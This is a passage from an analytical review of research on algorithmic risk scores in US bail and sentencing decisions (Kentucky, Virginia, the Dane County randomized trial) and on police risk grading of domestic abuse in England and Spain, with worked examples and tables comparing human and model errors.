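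Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared Kentucky with Virginia in a report for a legal advocacy group, the American Constitution Society. The group's *ACS Releases Roadblock to Reform* (2018) summarises their conclusion that risk assessment had not meaningfully reduced incarceration in either state, because judges had political reasons to look tough on crime. This can be consistent with Albright's findings because lenient bail and release are different outcomes. Some people who got lenient bail because of the law would otherwise have paid bail and gone home, so lenient bail can rise by 15 points while the jail population falls by much less.

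### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's legislature voted in 1994 to abolish parole, which meant longer stays for violent offenders and a risk of overfilled prisons. According to *Assessing Risk*, in *Judicature*, the state turned to risk assessment to free up space by sending fewer nonviolent offenders to prison. From the early 2000s, its sentencing guidelines included a score for people convicted of certain drug, theft and fraud offences. The guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison for anyone who scored below a cutoff, but judges made the final decision. *Judging Risk* reports that 46 per cent of the people who qualified for the assessment in 2016 scored below the cutoff.

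In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that judges changed their sentences in response to the score but departed from its recommendations in systematic ways. They report in their 2019 working paper that people just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and that their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Still, fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to jail or prison got one.

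Sentences also came to follow the score's order more closely for people whose scores were not near the cutoff. In the *Online Appendix* (2023), Stevenson and Doleac calculate how the tool would have scored people sentenced before it existed. Those with higher predicted risk were already getting longer sentences, so judges had been sorting by something related to risk. After the tool was introduced, the link between predicted risk and sentence length in months became about a quarter stronger.

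Total incarceration didn't fall. After the tool arrived, defendants whose offences it covered became 1 percentage point more likely to be locked up relative to those whose offences it didn't cover, a difference well within the range of chance. Judges mostly changed whom they locked up, in effect replacing some low scorers with high scorers while keeping the total about the same.

If judges had followed every recommendation, far fewer people would have been incarcerated. The incarceration rate falls by 19 percentage points in a simulation where everyone with a low score avoids jail and prison, and by 7 points in one where people with a low score whom the guidelines would have sent to prison get a year in jail instead.

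A second Virginia tool, for sex offenders, could only permit longer sentences for people with high scores, yet sentences became shorter overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores gave judges political protection to be lenient. They call this the Willie Horton hypothesis, after a prisoner whose crimes while on leave featured in attack adverts in the 1988 presidential election. Albright gives the same explanation for Kentucky, though here too judges may have concluded that most sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought.

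### Why reoffending did not fall

If the score had led judges to lock up riskier people in place of safer ones, new crimes should have fallen. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence of a fall. In the appendix, the share of defendants with a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 percentage points relative to the comparison group, with a standard error of 0.5, so a fall of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely. Convictions within three years of release show a clearer rise of 1.6 points, but when new charges are counted instead, the rise is half as large and could easily be chance.

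This looks very disappointing next to the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an algorithm making bail decisions cut crime by up to 24 per cent without jailing more people. But the Virginia judges only partly followed the score, and the score was weak, with an AUC of only 0.579. A machine-learning model that Stevenson and Doleac built using many more facts reached 0.591. They think both AUCs were low because the tool covered only people convicted of similar, fairly minor crimes, who are hard to tell apart.

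A rough calculation shows how little the scores could have reduced reoffending. Suppose there are 100 low scorers, 10 per cent of whom would reoffend if released, and 100 high scorers, 16 per cent of whom would. Because of the scores, judges release six more low scorers and imprison six more high scorers, and prison prevents every new crime. The change adds 0.6 reoffenders from the first group and removes 0.96 from the second. That leaves 0.36 fewer reoffenders among the 200, a fall of 0.18 percentage points, which is much too small for the study to detect. The lack of a measured fall in crime is therefore weak evidence that judges overrode the score badly.

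Stevenson and Doleac also considered whether prison cancelled the benefit by making people more likely to reoffend. They compared people on either side of the cutoff, some of whom went to prison only because of their score, and found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

### Youth as a reason for risk and for mercy

Judges departed most clearly from the score when sentencing young people. Virginia's tool counts youth as a risk factor, as almost every risk tool does, because young people reoffend more. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. In the appendix's figures, defendants under 23 got sentences about 23 per cent shorter than those of older defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge.

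The tool made judges somewhat harsher towards young defendants. Compared with older defendants, their chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points and the length of their sentences by 12 per cent. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that these relative increases would have been 15 points and 53 per cent if judges had followed every recommendation.

Whether this leniency puts cases in the wrong order depends on the purpose of the sentence. Suppose a judge can offer one place on a treatment programme instead of jail, and she gives it to a 20-year-old man with a high risk score rather than a 45-year-old man with a low one. That is the wrong order if the only aim is to jail the man more likely to reoffend. But she may have judged both risks correctly and given more weight to her belief that 20-year-olds are less to blame for what they do.

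Sentencing law gives a judge good grounds for leniency toward young defendants. Punishment is supposed to reflect blame as well as danger, and the US Supreme Court banned the death penalty for crimes committed before age 18 partly because young people are less to blame. That ruling doesn't cover a man of 20, but its reasoning still applies to him to some extent. The leniency was also systematic, as one would expect if judges were applying a shared principle rather than varying at random.

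But the legislature brought in the tool to choose nonviolent offenders for alternatives by their risk. The guideline sentence already reflected the offence and the criminal record, so arguably only risk should have decided who got an alternative. On that view, a judge who discounts the score for young offenders is changing the policy, and if places are limited, an older, safer person is locked up instead. Some judges may also mistakenly think a young man is less dangerous because they think he is less to blame. Court records can't show whether a judge made this mistake or was deliberately lenient, so a researcher would have to ask judges for their estimates of risk separately from their sentences.

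On this evidence, the leniency towards young defendants is better described as a lawful judgement with a downside than as a prediction error. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated how badly judges predict, because some of the apparent errors were mercy towards the young. That concern is reasonable for sentencing, but it applies less to the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, in which most judges did worse than the algorithm even when the comparison was limited to young defendants.

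Black defendants got sentences about 12 per cent longer than other defendants with the same risk score, guideline sentence and judge. The gap stayed the same when Stevenson and Doleac controlled for a second risk score that included race as a predictor, so differences in risk associated with race don't seem to explain it. Judges may have known facts that are missing from the records, but if they didn't, some black defendants served longer sentences than riskier white defendants for no lawful reason. The tool had no detectable effect on racial gaps in sentencing statewide, but the gaps grew in the courts that responded to it most.

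### Judges' interest in the score fades

The 2019 working paper also reports that Virginia's judges appeared to use the score less over time. Stevenson and Doleac infer that the judges didn't find it useful. The score's AUC of 0.579 is low enough to support that view, but judges rarely learn what becomes of the people they sentence and could hardly have measured its accuracy themselves. They may equally have gone back to old habits once the tool was no longer new. The finding deserves some caution because the abstract of the 2024 article doesn't mention the decline.

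If judges do use a score less over time, a study of the first year will exaggerate its lasting effect. Albright's data can't show whether use declined in Kentucky, because they end after two years, when the state replaced its checklist with the PSA.

### Other cutoffs, and a tool that stopped recommending release

Bo Cowgill applied the cutoff method to Florida COMPAS scores in *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion* (2018). Albright cites his study as evidence that a change of label affects what happens in a criminal case even when the score barely changes.

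David Hausman (2024) studied what happened when the risk tool used by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that detains people for deportation, stopped recommending release. According to Albright, the release rate then fell by half. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from losing the recommendation.

Arithmetic mistakes are perhaps the most direct test of whether judges follow a wrong recommendation. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl (2012) studied cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence that the guidelines recommended. Albright reports that mistakenly high or low recommendations still affected the sentence. A person whose form contained an addition error could therefore serve longer than someone whose case was worse.

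### One defendant at a time

None of these methods can show whether a judge was right about a particular person. After the law changed, about 29 in 100 Kentucky defendants with 13 points got lenient bail. Five or six of those 29 got it because of the recommendation and the rest would have got it anyway, but no one can tell from the data which ones. The records also don't show what the officer told the judge on the phone.

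A Virginia judge who overrode a low score and sent a man to prison may have known about a threat that the score left out, or she may have been tired. The sentencing data would look the same in both cases. An average over thousands of cases can show whether judges moved towards the score or away from it, but a lawyer challenging this man's sentence would learn almost nothing from that average.

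## The randomised trial of pretrial scores in Dane County

A randomised trial doesn't rely on the assumptions behind the Kentucky and Virginia studies, because the cases that come with a score are chosen at random. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe was the first trial of an algorithmic risk score's effect on real judges' decisions. It took place in Dane County, Wisconsin.

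### How the trial worked

Court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived and calculated the PSA for every case, but supplied a printout only when the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group because they didn't know which number came next. The printout gave the three PSA scores, the criminal history behind them and the recommendation from the county's matrix. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the lawyers on both sides could also see the printout. Part of any effect may therefore have come through the lawyers' arguments.

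A court commissioner, whom most of the research calls the judge, made the decision at a hearing soon after the arrest. The judge mainly chose between a signature bond, which frees the defendant on a signed promise to return, and cash bail of some amount. The judge could also order monitoring or drug tests, but the main analyses leave those out. With or without the printout, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and record. Unlike the participants in the vignette experiments, the judge therefore had plenty of private information.

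Raji and Liu (2025) say in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that only one judge took part. Danser and colleagues refer to "Commissioners" in the plural, so others may have sat during the later months, or the plural may just be a general term.

The trial ran from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up for each case. The most detailed analyses use 1,891 cases from the first 12 months, with only each person's first case included and one year of follow-up. The outcomes are missed court dates, new criminal activity (an arrest or citation for an offence that can lead to jail) and new violent criminal activity.

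### Which errors the trial can measure

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* compares the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score's recommendation alone. It counts two kinds of error, which are giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or offends, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond. The records show the first kind of error, but nobody can observe the second.

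Random assignment lets researchers tell whether the score changed the number of needless cash bails, even though they can't identify which bails were needless. Suppose that 70 of every 100 defendants in each group would cause no trouble on a signature bond. Without the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 52 of those 70, so the other 18 get cash bail needlessly. With the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 53, which leaves 17. Researchers don't know how many defendants would really cause no trouble, but needless cash bails fall by one per 100 defendants whatever that number is, as long as it is the same in both groups.

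The real figures for new criminal activity, from the first published version of the data, are close to these.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond, no new offence | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new offence | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |

Needless cash bails fell by 0.7 percentage points and failed signature bonds by 1.1, so the judge made slightly fewer errors with the score. But chance could move the total error rate by about seven points in either direction in a simple comparison of groups this size. The published analysis, which is more precise because it adjusts for recorded facts about each case, finds no significant change in errors for any of the three outcomes.

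### What the printout changed

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases without the printout and 75.5 per cent with it. Only the 5.6-point difference (standard error 2.0) shows the printout's influence, because the judge hadn't seen the score in the cases without it.

The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group. The printout seems to have changed who got cash bail but had little effect on how many people did, so the trial happens to compare the judge's ordering of defendants with and without the score. The ordering with the score was not measurably better.

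Even a useful score would have been hard to detect because so few decisions changed. Suppose that in every 100 cases, the printout led to three cash bails being set for people with a 35 per cent risk of a new offence instead of people with a 20 per cent risk. Each change would prevent 0.3 errors on average, or 0.9 per 100 cases in total, which is far too few for a trial of this size to detect. The trial is good evidence against a large benefit, but it can't distinguish a small benefit from none.

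Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, found that types and amounts of bail varied less among cases with a printout. This could mean that the judge was less influenced by noise, or made less use of good private information.

The judge may also have used the score differently for women and men. Imai and colleagues found signs that the printout made decisions more lenient for women at every risk level and stricter for men with high scores. Selective adherence would produce this kind of pattern, but only 400 of the 1,891 defendants were women, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

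Danser and colleagues report similar results from the full 30 months. When the court had the printout, 45 per cent of people with a new-arrest score of 5 got a signature bond, compared with 58 per cent when it didn't. Yet 28 per cent of all defendants with a printout went on to new criminal activity, compared with 27 per cent of those without one. Missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly either.

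Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. The first is that the PSA sorted people poorly in Dane County, where released defendants with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The second is that cash bail changed the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of defendants. If the second is right, even a judge who ranked every case perfectly by risk could have prevented few offences by deciding who got cash bail.

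The count of errors treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would have offended on a signature bond, even if he pays the bail and offends anyway. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose distinguishing between defendants whom cash bail would stop from offending and those who would offend either way. They also allow for defendants who would offend only if given cash bail.

### The recommendation on its own

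The trial had no group in which the recommendation automatically set bail. But researchers know the recommendation in every case, so they need to examine only the cases where the judge departed from it.

In the group without the printout, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 284 cases. In 195 of them the recommendation was cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, so the outcome is known. In the other 89 the recommendation was a signature bond and the judge required cash bail, so nobody knows what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. Suppose 65 of the 195 went on to offend. Following the recommendation in those 195 cases would have avoided 65 failed signature bonds and added 130 needless cash bails. In the other 89, it would have removed a needless cash bail for each defendant who would not have offended and added a failed signature bond for each who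 would have. Depending on how many of the 89 would have offended, needless cash bails would rise by between 41 and 130, and the change in total errors would range from a fall of 24 to a rise of 154.

The published ranges are narrower because they also use the cases with printouts, but they show the same pattern. For all three outcomes, the recommendation alone would have produced more needless cash bails than the judge did. The evidence on total errors is less clear, though it favours the judge for violent offences. For missed court dates, the paper's introduction also reports significantly more errors from the recommendation, but its later analysis clearly favours the judge only if a needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date.

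Even the result for violence depends on how bad each error is. The judge is clearly better than the recommendation if a needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent offence by someone on a signature bond. Many people would put the figure much lower, and at those weightings the data can't show which is better. The recommendation was not clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried. They also gave the facts used by the PSA to Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, and it too produced more needless cash bails than the judge.

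The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, and the judge required it in about 25 per cent. Since only about 5 per cent of defendants had a new violent offence, nearly every cash bail counts as an error when violence is the outcome. If requiring bail unnecessarily and failing to require it for a defendant who turns violent count as equal errors, never requiring cash bail would produce fewer errors than either the judge or the recommendation. The judge's better result may therefore reflect leniency, and doesn't show that the judge ranked defendants by risk better than the PSA did.

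### Why a larger bail study favoured the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues found that about nine in ten bail judges did worse than the algorithm. Their comparison holds each judge's release rate fixed and the Dane County comparison does not, so both results could be true of the same judge and the same score, though they seem to contradict each other. An invented example with 100 defendants, 25 of whom would offend if released on a signature bond, shows how.

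| Who gets cash bail | Cash bails | Needless cash bails | Failed signature bonds | All errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The judge's choice | 25 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| The 25 highest scores | 25 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Everyone above the matrix's cutoff | 36 | 24 | 13 | 37 |

The score may order these defendants better than the judge does, but its recommendation may still lead to more errors because the county set the cutoff too low. If so, raising the cutoff would reduce those errors. Researchers could test this explanation by choosing a cutoff that gives cash bail to 25 per cent of defendants and estimating the errors again, because their method works for any rule they can apply to the recorded facts.

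Evidence from Utah supports the idea that a recommendation's harshness depends mostly on where the tool is used. *Triage Score* uses a later trial of the PSA there, covering 9,855 cases in four counties, in which judges decided from paper files without a hearing. When judges did not see the PSA, they required cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7 per cent of cases, and released the defendant against a recommendation of cash bail in 5.0 per cent. The PSA was thus much more lenient than the Utah judges, although it had been harsher than the judge in Wisconsin. Seeing it raised the Utah judges' agreement with it from about 42 to 48 per cent, a change similar to Dane County's but towards leniency.

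Other differences between the studies may matter too. The Dane County judge could be as good as the few judges in the larger study who beat the algorithm. This judge also sometimes heard from lawyers on both sides, and so probably had more private information. If the PSA sorted people unusually badly in Dane County, it was easier to beat.

The studies also treat cash bail differently. Angelova and colleagues count a defendant as detained only if he stays in jail, whereas a Dane County defendant who pays and goes home can still count as a case of needless cash bail. In the first version of the data, 23 per cent of the people given cash bail had a new offence within the follow-up period, so clearly many of them were not in jail the whole time.

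The difference in strictness is the most convincing explanation because it could reverse the result by itself. The other explanations are plausible, but there is no way to separate them with only one judge. The trial's main finding was that the printout didn't measurably improve the judge's decisions. This is compatible with the larger study, because judges who often override a score for poor reasons would gain little from seeing it.

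### When the judge sees a score only half the time

The standard analysis of the trial assumes that a printout in one case doesn't affect decisions in others. Raji and Liu doubt this, because people like to decide consistently. A judge who sees a score in only half of cases might get into the habit of ignoring it, but might use it if it came with every case. The judge might also learn the score's logic and apply it to cases without a printout, which would make the two groups look more alike.

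Raji and Liu model the chance that a judge follows a recommendation she disagrees with. In their exposure model, the chance rises with the share of past cases that came with a score. In their capacity model, she can act on only so many high-risk cases, so the chance falls as she sees more high-risk scores. (A third model has her lose trust as she sees the score make mistakes, but bail judges rarely learn the outcome soon enough for that.)

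Suppose that 35 per cent of scores are high, and that the share of defendants with cash bail would rise by 10 percentage points if the judge always followed the recommendations. Showing her the scores then raises that share by 10 points multiplied by her chance of following the recommendations. These numbers and the others in this table are invented.

| Chance of following the recommendation | Effect if half of cases have a score | Effect if every case has a score |
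| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure: 0.2 + 0.4 × share of cases with a score | 4.0 points | 6.0 points |
| Capacity: 0.5 − 0.4 × share of cases with a high score shown | 4.3 points | 3.6 points |

A trial like Dane County's would understate the effect of using the score in every case if exposure matters most, and overstate it if capacity matters most. The researchers who ran the trial had tested whether earlier cases affected later ones and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test only reshuffles the order of the cases. The judge sees a score in about half the cases in any order, so the test can't detect an effect of the overall share of cases with scores.

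Their evidence that this matters comes from simulations. They took the Dane County cases, assigned them to imaginary judges who behaved as the models assume, and changed how often each judge saw a score. The estimated effect on decisions changed by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The data included only 154 non-white women, so their estimate was probably already unstable. The simulations show how wrong a trial's estimate could be if judges behave this way, but they don't show whether the Dane County judge did.

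More exposure alone probably wouldn't have produced a large benefit. The judges in the larger bail study had a score in every case and still often overrode it. Following the score more often would also help only if its recommendations were better than the decisions they replaced, which is doubtful with the cutoff Dane County chose.

Raji and Liu recommend randomising judges as well as cases, so that some judges see a score in every case and others in only some cases or none. Such a trial needs many judges, because with only a few, ordinary differences between them could look like an effect of the score. A court with a single judge could instead provide scores in some months and not in others, though other changes over time might distort the comparison. Raji and Liu also call for trials that vary the cutoff for a high-risk label. In their simulations of the capacity model, a lower cutoff meant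 more high-risk labels and a smaller effect on decisions, so a trial with one cutoff may not reliably predict how judges would respond to another.

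## Police grading of domestic abuse in England and Spain

The judge in Dane County could ignore a computed score, but police who handle domestic abuse in England and Wales don't receive one. They ask the victim a set of questions and choose the risk grade themselves. In Spain, police also ask questions, but the VioGén system computes the grade and the officer decides whether to keep it. English records therefore show how well officers order cases on their own. Spanish officers nearly always accept the formula's order, so the main question there is what happens as a result.

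### From the call to protection in England and Wales

*Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Black, Grogger and colleagues, 2023) describes how police usually respond to a domestic abuse call. A call handler asks who is involved and whether anyone has injuries or weapons, then gives the call a priority grade. A dispatcher sends a nearby officer, who makes sure everyone is safe and goes through the DASH form (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour Based Violence) with the victim. Its 27 questions include whether she is very frightened, whether the abuse is getting worse and whether the abuser has ever tried to strangle her.

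The officer then grades the case standard, medium or high. A high grade means that the officer sees signs of a risk of serious harm that could happen at any time. No formula adds up the answers. Guidance suggests 14 "yes" answers as a threshold for high, but tells officers to use their professional judgement. In some forces, a specialist later sets or checks the grade.

Cases graded high go to a multi-agency risk assessment conference, where police and other services agree a plan for the victim. She may get help with safety planning, housing or a restraining order. Victims in cases graded medium get much less help, so who receives most of the protection depends on whether a case is graded medium or high.

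Police forces set very different thresholds for grading a domestic abuse case high risk. *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2014 police inspectorate report with figures for 28 forces. Ten forces graded fewer than 10 per cent of cases high risk, while three graded more than 80 per cent high risk, which does little to prioritise cases.

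### How well officers' grades predict another attack

Turner, Medina and Brown (2019), in *Dashing Hopes*, studied an unnamed large city police force. For each couple, they used only the first incident recorded after at least two years without another, which gave them 41,570 cases between partners or former partners. In 5.6 per cent of these, the victim suffered a serious violent or sexual crime within a year.

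Officers had graded 3.7 per cent of the cases as high risk, but 94.3 per cent of the victims who came to serious harm were in cases graded lower. The AUC of the three grades was 0.544. Officers would have made fewer errors by grading every case as standard risk, but that would have left nobody protected.

The results from Manchester are similar. Grogger and colleagues used 165,064 calls to Greater Manchester Police between 2014 and 2018, including repeat calls about the same couple. They checked whether police recorded violence with injury or a sexual offence between the same two people within a year of each call. They set aside a tenth of the couples, who accounted for 16,203 calls, to test their statistical models. Such an offence followed 1,917 of those calls, and officers had not graded 1,702 of the 1,917 as high risk.

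Officers graded 1,380 of the calls high. If they had picked 1,380 calls at random, another attack would have followed about 163 of them. It actually followed 215, so the questionnaire and the officers' judgement together added about 50 correct grades. (Turner's unnamed force could be the same one, so the two studies may not be independent evidence.)

### What statistical models achieved, and the false alarms

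Grogger and colleagues trained models to make the same prediction. Some used the DASH answers and the officer's grade, while others used two years of police records on both people, such as earlier calls, crimes and violence.

| Who or what graded the 16,203 calls | Graded high | Correct (another attack followed) | Attacks missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officers | 1,380 | 215 | 1,702 | 1,165 |
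| Logistic regression on DASH answers and officer's grade | 1,238 | 297 | 1,620 | 941 |
| Random forest on police records | 1,388 | 456 | 1,461 | 932 |
| Random forest on police records, with a missed attack counted as ten times as bad as a false alarm | 7,314 | 1,330 | 587 | 5,984 |

The fairest comparison is between the officers and the random forest that graded only eight more calls high than they did. The random forest identified more than twice as many of the calls that came before another attack, but it still missed about three quarters of such calls.

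The AUCs exaggerate the difference between the officers and this random forest. The officers' AUC was 0.515 and the model's was 0.687, but the researchers reduced the officers' grades to "high" or "not high", while the model could rank calls by predicted probability. If the model's output is reduced to the same two grades, its AUC falls to about 0.59.

The model in the last row of the table missed only 587 attacks, but it graded 45 per cent of all calls high, and more than four in five of those grades were false alarms. Across the whole sample, that rate would produce about 17,000 high grades a year instead of about 3,200. No multi-agency meeting could make careful plans for 17,000 cases, so someone would still have to choose among them.

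Grogger and colleagues accept this and suggest running the model when a call arrives to pick out cases unlikely to lead to violence, then using a more discriminating test on the rest. They tried using the DASH answers for the second test, but it picked out very few cases whatever weight they gave to missed attacks.

Turner and colleagues had less success with their own models, which used only the DASH answers. The best simple model had an AUC of 0.596. They estimate that if it had graded as many cases high-risk as officers did, it would have identified about 40 more of the roughly 1,800 victims a year who came to serious harm. The estimate of 40 is rough because in their comparison officers identified 8.6 per cent of these victims, but in their main results the figure is 5.7 per cent.

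### Bad answers and bad use of good answers

Part of the problem is that the information officers collect can be inaccurate. Turner and colleagues checked answers to one DASH question, about whether the abuser had ever been in trouble with the police, against the force's own records. They found that 92 per cent of the "yes" answers matched the records, but 52 per cent of the "no" answers did not. Officers could have looked this up, and policy required them to.

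A victim may also have good reasons to keep quiet, because she is answering intimate questions from a stranger soon after an assault and may fear what her partner will do if he finds out. Errors in these answers carry over into a model trained on them, which is probably one reason the models that used police records did better.

But officers also made poor use of the information they had. In Turner's data, the answers that most influenced the grade were whether the victim was frightened and whether the abuse was getting worse, though neither was much use for predicting serious harm. The abuser's criminal record and problems with drugs, alcohol or mental health predicted it better, but still weakly.

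The questionnaire is also harder to interpret than it looks. In Manchester, a "yes" to any single question was associated with a higher chance of another attack. When the researchers considered all the answers together, several of these associations reversed. For example, victims who were very frightened were less likely to suffer another recorded attack than victims who gave the same other answers but were not very frightened. Perhaps frightened victims leave or take precautions. An officer would have to know which answers indicate lower risk once the others are considered, and the form doesn't show this.

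Officers are unlikely to learn this from experience. The busiest officer in the Manchester data handled 282 of these calls in more than four years, and officers may never find out what happened in the cases they graded. *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, 2024) cites earlier research in three forces in which very few officers could remember any training specifically on risk assessment.

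### Attacks that protection may have prevented

These results may be unfair to officers, because a correct high grade looks like a false alarm if protection then prevents the attack.

Black and colleagues tried to measure how well protection works. They compared protected cases with unprotected ones, giving more weight to unprotected cases that resembled the protected ones in their DASH answers, police records and other facts. Charging the abuser reduced later violence by about 5 percentage points, nearly 40 per cent of the average rate. The process that starts with a high grade had no discernible effect, which Grogger estimates at 0.7 percentage points.

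If that is right, protection prevented only about ten attacks among the 1,380 Manchester calls that officers graded high. Adding those ten would raise the share of attacks that officers foresaw from 11.2 to 11.7 per cent. But the comparison assumes that the records include everything that affects both the grade and the danger. If officers gave high grades to women who were in more danger than the records showed, both the protection and the officers' judgement worked better than the estimate suggests.

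Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026), in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, correct for this problem case by case. They could not use the methods used to study bail judges, because police do not assign officers to incidents at random. According to Grogger's slides from an earlier stage of the project, they instead used a causal forest, a relative of the random forest, to estimate how much protection changes the chance of another attack in each kind of case. They then worked backwards from what happened to what would have happened without protection.

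Suppose an officer grades 100 calls high and another attack follows 16 of them. If the causal forest estimates that protection lowered the risk by 5 percentage points, about 21 of the victims would have been attacked again without it. So about five of the 84 apparent false alarms were correct predictions.

In the earlier results, the correction gave officers more correct predictions and fewer false alarms, as expected, but their skill was still fairly low. The 2026 paper also found fairly low skill, and in some cases predictions that were worse than chance. Predictions are worse than chance when the victims an officer grades high are in less danger than those she grades lower.

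The low average across officers is much firmer evidence than any single officer's record. The earlier analysis covered officers with at least 100 cases. An officer with exactly 100 might grade nine of them high. At an average risk of about 12 per cent, someone who picked those nine at random would have no correct high grades about a third of the time, so some officers would fall below chance through bad luck alone.

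The correction also depends on the same assumption about recorded facts as the study of protection. The assumption is more believable here than in many settings because the researchers have the full questionnaire as well as police records, but officers may still have noticed dangers that nobody wrote down.

### Which facts officers weighed too heavily

Grogger and colleagues conclude in the 2026 paper that the poor predictions were mistakes, and they find signs of several biases. One is overreaction, or changing a prediction by more than the evidence justifies. Another is representativeness, the shortcut that also seemed to affect bail judges after a shocking case. They also report evidence of categorization, which means treating everything in a group as alike, and selective attention, which means noticing some facts and overlooking others.

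Grogger's figures come from the earlier stage of the research, and the final paper may have revised them. The researchers estimated how much each DASH answer changed the chance of a high grade and the corrected chance of another attack. An injury to the victim raised the chance of a high grade by 8.4 percentage points more than it raised the corrected chance of another attack. The difference was 9.2 points for threats to harm children and 11.5 points for a threat to kill the victim.

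A difference like this does not prove that officers overreact, because grades can change more than the risks do even when an officer makes no mistake. An officer who estimates every risk correctly and grades everyone above 20 per cent as high risk will raise a person's grade to high when a fact moves their risk from 19 to 21 per cent.

The direction of the effects is more convincing. In the 2020 analysis, threats to kill and threats to children were associated with slightly *fewer* later attacks once the other answers were taken into account. An officer trying only to predict another attack should not have raised the grade because of these threats.

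However, an officer who puts a death threat first may be trying to prevent a killing. A high grade is supposed to mean a risk of serious harm, but the study's measure also includes attacks that leave a black eye or a graze. The gravest injuries occurred in only about 1 per cent of cases, too few to predict separately. Data on less serious injuries can't show whether an officer is wrong to give the threat priority.

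That defence doesn't cover the warning signs officers missed. They consistently raised the grade for rare facts that are more common in repeat cases, such as attempted strangulation or the use of weapons. But the abuser's problems with alcohol or drugs and his history with the police, two common facts that also predict attacks, had no effect on the grade. In the 2020 analysis, alcohol or drug problems raised the odds of another attack by about 45 per cent, more than almost any other answer. They came up in nearly 40 per cent of incidents, so Grogger concludes that many victims at risk went without protection because officers ignored these problems.

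This is understandable when only a few victims can have a high grade, because a fact that applies to two cases in five seems a poor way to choose who gets one. But the fact should still decide between cases that are otherwise equal, and officers apparently gave it no weight.

### Why extra information helped some officers

Officers learn things that the form doesn't record. They see the home, hear how the couple talk and may remember earlier visits. In the 2026 paper, using information from outside the questionnaire made higher-skill officers' predictions more accurate and lower-skill officers' predictions less accurate.

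The high-skill and low-skill bail judges in Angelova's study differed in the same way. In both settings, discretion helps or hurts depending on who uses it, and an average over everyone does not show this.

One explanation is that lower-skill officers see the same things as skilled officers but misread them. For example, a suspect's rudeness to the police might influence the grade without predicting anything. Another is that skilled officers obtain better information. Turner and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this, as the officers who predicted best had also recorded DASH answers more closely related to later harm. This suggests that they were better at getting victims to talk.

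If skilled officers mainly interpret evidence better, a formula that weighs the answers could help other officers. But if they mainly conduct better interviews, the formula would still have to use the poor answers that other officers collect. The evidence so far doesn't show which explanation is right, and both may be true.

### From the report to protection in Spain

VioGén has worked since 2007. A case usually begins when a woman reports a partner or former partner to the police. Officers can also open one without her complaint, under a procedure called Protocol Zero, and such cases make up 25 to 30 per cent of new ones, according to El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026). An officer fills in the questionnaire, and the computed grade runs from low to extreme. (Older cases could also have a grade below low, which English-language reports call negligible.)

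The grade determines how much protection the police provide. A woman with a low grade may get occasional contact and advice, while one with an extreme grade should get constant protection. Officers repeat the assessment as the case goes on. El País reports more than eight million assessments in almost 900,000 cases, or about nine per case, and says more than 100,000 cases are active.

Spain's formula applies the same weights everywhere, so it should avoid the variation found in England, where some forces grade 10 per cent of cases as high risk and others grade 80 per cent. The result still depends on what the victim says and what the officer records.

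### Do officers keep the grade 95 per cent of the time?

The best-known claim about VioGén is that officers keep its grade in about 95 per cent of cases. Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré attributed the figure to officials in *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (*The New York Times*, 2024). The Eticas Foundation, a non-profit that examines algorithms, had given the same figure in its *External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which it carried out without access to the system's data. Both accounts therefore seem to rely on the Spanish authorities. The figure is plausible, but outsiders have not confirmed it, and it predates VioGén 2, which the ministry announced in January 2025.

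Officers can apparently raise the grade but not lower it, since accounts of the older protocol describe manual changes only as a way to give the victim more protection than the formula's grade would provide. If so, the 95 per cent includes both cases in which officers agreed with the grade and cases in which they thought it too high but could not lower it. In all of the other 5 per cent, the officer thought the danger was greater than the formula's grade indicated.

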